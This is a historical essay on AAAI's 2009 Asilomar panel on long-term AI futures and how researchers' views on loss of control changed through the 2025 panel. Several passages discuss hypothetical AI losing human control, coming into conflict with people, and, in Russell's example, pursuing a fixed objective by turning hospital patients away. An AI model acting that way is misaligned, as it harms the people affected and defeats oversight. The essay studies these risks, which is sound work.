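Kautz told the Toronto conference in July 2012 that AI's old dream was "no longer fanciful". AAAI had already studied what might happen if researchers achieved it. Eric Horvitz commissioned the study as president in 2008 and led it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. People in the field call it the Asilomar study, after the Californian conference centre where the panel met in February 2009. It is the best evidence of how prominent AI researchers regarded long-term risk shortly before Kautz took office.

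### The panel and its task

AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the next two presidents after Kautz, Manuela Veloso and Thomas Dietterich, but not Kautz himself. Sebastian Thrun and Andrew Ng, who both later spoke at the Toronto conference, were also members.

Under its terms of reference, the panel was to consider when machines might match or surpass human intelligence, and how disruptive that might be. It was also to respond to fears that people could lose control of intelligent machines, examine the social, economic, legal and ethical effects of AI, and consider whether researchers needed guidelines or autonomous systems needed built-in rules of behaviour.

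The debate drew on two ideas from outside mainstream AI research. One is the "intelligence explosion" proposed by the statistician I. J. Good, in which a machine that is good enough at designing machines builds a better one, which then builds a better one still. The other is the novelist Vernor Vinge's "singularity", a point at which machines become so intelligent that people can no longer usefully predict the future. Vinge spoke at AAAI-10.

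Whether self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how much each redesign adds. Suppose the first redesign improves a machine by 10 units and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain never exceeds 20 units. If each redesign instead adds one and a half times as much as the one before, the total passes 1,100 after ten redesigns. In general, if the ratio of each gain to the previous one is constant, the total levels off when that ratio is less than 1 and grows without limit when it is 1 or more. Nobody in 2009 had a reliable way to estimate the ratio, or even to measure intelligence in units like these.

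The panel worked in three groups. David McAllester chaired the one on the pace of AI and the control of machines, and David Waltz chaired the one on ethics and law. According to AAAI's page on the study, Milind Tambe's group was to study potentially disruptive advances, but the panel's report describes the group's subject as shorter-term challenges.

After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met at Asilomar, and its two chairs published an interim report in August 2009. A final report does not seem to have followed. The panel's page on AAAI's website still has only the interim report, the slides from a conference briefing and a link to press coverage.

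### What the panel concluded

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. They thought the public, novelists and futurists dwelt on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked the more ordinary effects of AI. The panel's group on control suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and focusing on problems researchers could already work on.

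The panel did not dismiss the subject entirely. Its members agreed that researchers should find better ways to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected results. Some also wanted to define an intelligence explosion better and classify the forms it might take, to help researchers estimate how likely and dangerous each one was.

These recommendations are somewhat in tension, since the panel wanted to reassure the public before anyone had done the research that would show how much reassurance was justified. The panelists knew the technology well, and they could think something improbable without being able to calculate its probability. But the report gives little of their reasoning and no figures or dates, so readers had to rely mostly on the panelists' authority.

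The report is more specific about nearer-term harms. Horvitz and Selman warned that criminals, organisations or hostile governments might build malicious software that learned about people over a long period and then secretly acted against them. They knew of no such attacks yet, but recommended working on security, cryptography and detecting intruders without waiting for evidence of one. The panel also wanted more research on using AI to protect privacy, on machines that could explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and on smooth transfers of control between machines and people.

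The panel discussed legal and ethical questions, including who should be liable when an autonomous system caused harm that nobody had foreseen. Such systems might one day choose medical treatments or weapon targets, or advise the people who chose them. The panel also discussed how people would respond to machines that appeared to care about them but had no feelings. Horvitz and Selman recommended more research and the involvement of ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, but they did not recommend a code of ethics.

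The choice of Asilomar recalled a 1975 meeting there, where molecular biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different sources. Horvitz and Selman admired that meeting's clear report and sense of social responsibility, but saw no further similarity. The biologists had met during a moratorium on some of their research and urgently needed to respond to a fast-moving technique. AI had progressed steadily, and the pace disappointed many of its researchers.

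### The case for taking the danger seriously

The panel felt little urgency mainly because past progress had been slow. This was a reasonable argument in a field with a history of broken promises, and many of the people who predicted a singularity had little evidence of their own. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, recounts that the British astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". The history treats this scepticism as reasonable because the early warnings lacked both a formal framework and supporting observations. Kurzweil was also mostly an optimist, and the panel cited him as the leading example of the utopian view.

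In 2012 the book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the panel's report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), with a critical reply by Itamar Arel and a shorter comment by Vinge.

Arel agreed that human-level AI remained an unfulfilled dream, but thought the panel had let disappointment limit its view of the future. He argued that a conceptual breakthrough could come fairly soon and that past failures did not rule one out. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was plausible and ask how long people would be able to control its development, how to keep it from hostile groups, and whether a conflict of interests between people and machines could end in catastrophe. He added that a human-level machine would not necessarily think or behave like a human, and warned that dismissing such possibilities could prove "a historical mistake of epic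 proportions".

His description of the panel was a little unfair. It had doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a loss of control, but it had not ruled out human-level machines, and some of its members wanted more research on the explosion. He and the panel mainly disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Waiting for clear signs of danger is risky if a breakthrough might arrive with little warning and the preparations would take a long time. The panel applied this reasoning to criminal software but not to loss of control.

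Arel gave deep learning as his example of a promising technique, when it was still marginal at AAAI's conferences. It was a good choice, although he credited its emergence to discoveries about the brain. Selman later gave more weight to computing power and data, and Horvitz thought people who compared such networks to the brain were relying mostly on intuition.

Vinge was much less critical than Arel. He agreed with the panel that cooperation between people and machines was important, and thought better tools for it were the most important way to ensure a good outcome. He also thought that talk of a singularity was only partly about avoiding disaster, and expected more and more people to join the effort, mostly for happy reasons.

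### The code of ethics Kautz expected

The University of Rochester published its press release on Kautz's election in the same month as the interim report. The release described the panel's subject as the potential dangers of AI in military systems, which was only a small part of the terms of reference. Horvitz and Selman mentioned weapons targeting once, as an example of a high-stakes decision.

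In the release, Kautz expected AAAI to be instrumental "soon" in devising a code of ethics for responsible research "in such areas". In context, "such areas" means military AI or similarly dangerous work, not AI research in general. The university's press office paraphrased his forecast, so the emphasis on the military may not have been his. The forecast is still the clearest evidence that he took the risks of AI seriously before he became president, though it does not show what he thought about a loss of human control.

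Neither ethics nor long-term risk appears in the minutes of the Executive Council's call on 27 April 2012. AAAI recorded that Kautz took part, as did Horvitz and Veloso, who had both served on the Asilomar panel. All three had a known interest in the subject and could have reported on a code if the council had been preparing one. But the minutes of one meeting cannot prove that the council never discussed the subject.

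Some AAAI members were interested in nearer-term questions of control. In autumn 2012 the society announced a symposium on human control of swarms of robots or other machines, and another for the following spring on trust and autonomous systems. One of the three organisers of the trust symposium worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Both symposiums took place after Kautz left office, and AAAI's announcements do not link them to him or to the Asilomar study.

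The council adopted a code of professional ethics on 28 January 2019, almost nine and a half years after the press release and six and a half years after Kautz's presidency ended. AAAI played little part in devising the code, which it adapted from a 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computer scientists. AAAI credits an ACM task force with developing the original.

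The code covers the whole profession and has no section on military research. The closest rule requires that when harm is an intentional part of a system, those responsible make sure the harm is ethically justified. Other rules cover honesty, discrimination and privacy. AI professionals should also take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce risks in machine-learning systems. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess them often as its use develops, or not deploy it. AAAI can suspend or expel members who break the code.

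Kautz was right that AAAI would eventually have a code, but he was wrong about the timing, and AAAI adopted a different code from the one in the press release.

### How researchers' views changed

In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a talk about five years after the Asilomar study, Selman recalled that the general feeling in 2009 had been that AI needed careful study but not urgent action. The warnings came from outside the field, and researchers found them alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Since then, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

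The main reason he gave was that machines were beginning to see and hear. For fifty years, researchers had developed methods of planning, reasoning and learning while assuming that something else would supply information about the world. Even Thrun's prize-winning driverless car of 2005 had, in Selman's view, driven "blind". Once perception worked, researchers could connect it to these existing methods and make many of them more useful. A robot could, for example, recognise from video what a person was doing, anticipate what they would do next, and plan how to help.

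Selman attributed much of the advance to deep learning. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but it had needed vastly more computing power and data, and many researchers had given up on neural networks in the meantime. He acknowledged that the field had not predicted deep learning's success. This supports Arel's point that experts may not see a breakthrough coming, but it doesn't show that the next one would lead to an intelligence explosion.

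He was less sure that machines would soon have common sense. His example was a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". People know at once that the table was made of Styrofoam, but grammatically "it" could also refer to the ball. Language models can now handle questions like this easily.

Researchers still did not agree about what to do. Selman again compared AI with recombinant DNA, this time to explain why AI would be harder to regulate. Biologists could physically contain their experiments and ban the most dangerous ones. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but the underlying technology, such as face recognition, already existed or had peaceful uses. He thought it was more promising to build safeguards into the systems themselves, such as mathematically proven limits on their behaviour or a separate program monitoring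 them. Such a proof depends on an accurate description of the world, so it could fail in new and unpredictable surroundings.

Selman based his account on his own impression, not a survey, but he was well placed to notice a change. He had led the Asilomar panel and helped choose the papers for AAAI's 2012 conference in Toronto.

He cited Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, among others. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argued that AI developers usually build machines to pursue a fixed objective, which becomes more dangerous as the machines improve because people cannot specify what they want completely and correctly. A system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list, for instance, might do so by turning patients away. Russell proposed making machines uncertain about people's true objectives, which would give the machines a reason to ask before acting and to accept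 correction. His argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, so the panel's scepticism about one does not rebut it.

Horvitz responded to the questions left over from Asilomar by arranging for regular studies. In early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to Stanford University, with a new panel every five years to assess AI and its effects. The university accepted in June. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) listed eighteen topics, including warfare, the economy, criminal uses of AI and threats to democracy.

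Horvitz treated loss of control over AI as a separate topic, asking whether it was possible, how it might happen, and what research could make it less likely. In 2009 his panel had wanted to spread the message that it was improbable, but he now treated it more as an open question. Even so, he expected delays in putting useful AI to work to remain a bigger problem than the concerns some people had raised, since slow adoption in medicine was already causing deaths. He also worried that unfounded fears could stop valuable research.

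The programme's first panel was closer to the mood of 2009. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) found no reason to think that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind". No one had built a machine with long-term goals of its own, and the panel did not expect anyone to do so in the near future. The panel described AI systems as specialised tools that each took years to develop, which is no longer true of the most capable ones. Five of its seventeen members, including its chair, Peter Stone, had served on the Asilomar panel, so the shift that Selman noticed had not led to a new consensus. The panel left out military uses, the subject on which Kautz had expected a code, because its task was to study life in a typical North American city.

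### Kautz's later views and AAAI's 2025 panel

In the abstract of his 2020 lecture to AAAI, Kautz wrote that the stakes in the third AI summer were "incalculably higher" than before. High stakes can mean great benefits as well as dangers, so this remark alone does not show that he had come to fear a loss of control.

Kautz's more recent work on risk concerns reliability. He served on AAAI's presidential panel on the future of AI research, which published its report in March 2025, and chaired the report's chapter on factuality and trustworthiness. In that chapter, AAAI (2025) described factuality and trustworthiness as the largest topic of AI research and reported that most scientists were pessimistic about solving its problems soon.

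The chapter explains why language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, make false statements. They reconstruct facts from scattered pieces of information rather than looking them up in a fixed store, and can produce something plausible but untrue. One remedy is to have the system search for relevant documents and base its answer on them. This helps only if the documents are good, and a system that searches the whole web may repeat a satirical article as fact. Developers also train models on people's judgements of their answers, but employing thousands of people to judge them is expensive.

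Kautz's chapter defines trustworthiness to include robustness, being understandable to people, and respect for human values. The last of these is close to Russell's concern, but the chapter leaves the question of values to other parts of the report. Russell was also on the panel, as were Horvitz, Selman and five other members of the Asilomar study.

The 2025 report has separate chapters on ethics and safety and on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's). Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, wrote in the introduction that ethics and safety had become central themes at all the major AI conferences. She also observed that researchers increasingly study behaviour that emerges from AI systems instead of properties they have designed and checked, which makes careful testing more important. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman had recommended research on verifying the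 behaviour of complex systems, among several areas for future work.

AAAI remains cautious about how soon AGI will arrive. *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, a Gizmodo article, described the association's 2025 report as sceptical that current approaches would lead to it. The article referred to a panel of hundreds of researchers, apparently combining the panel of about two dozen with the 475 people who answered its survey. About 62 percent of those who gave an estimate thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities, and the survey predates the more capable systems of late 2025 and 2026.

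AAAI has continued the discussion since then. *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), published by the news site AIhub, introduced a series of recorded discussions between members of the team behind the panel's report. The first, in December 2025, was about AGI.
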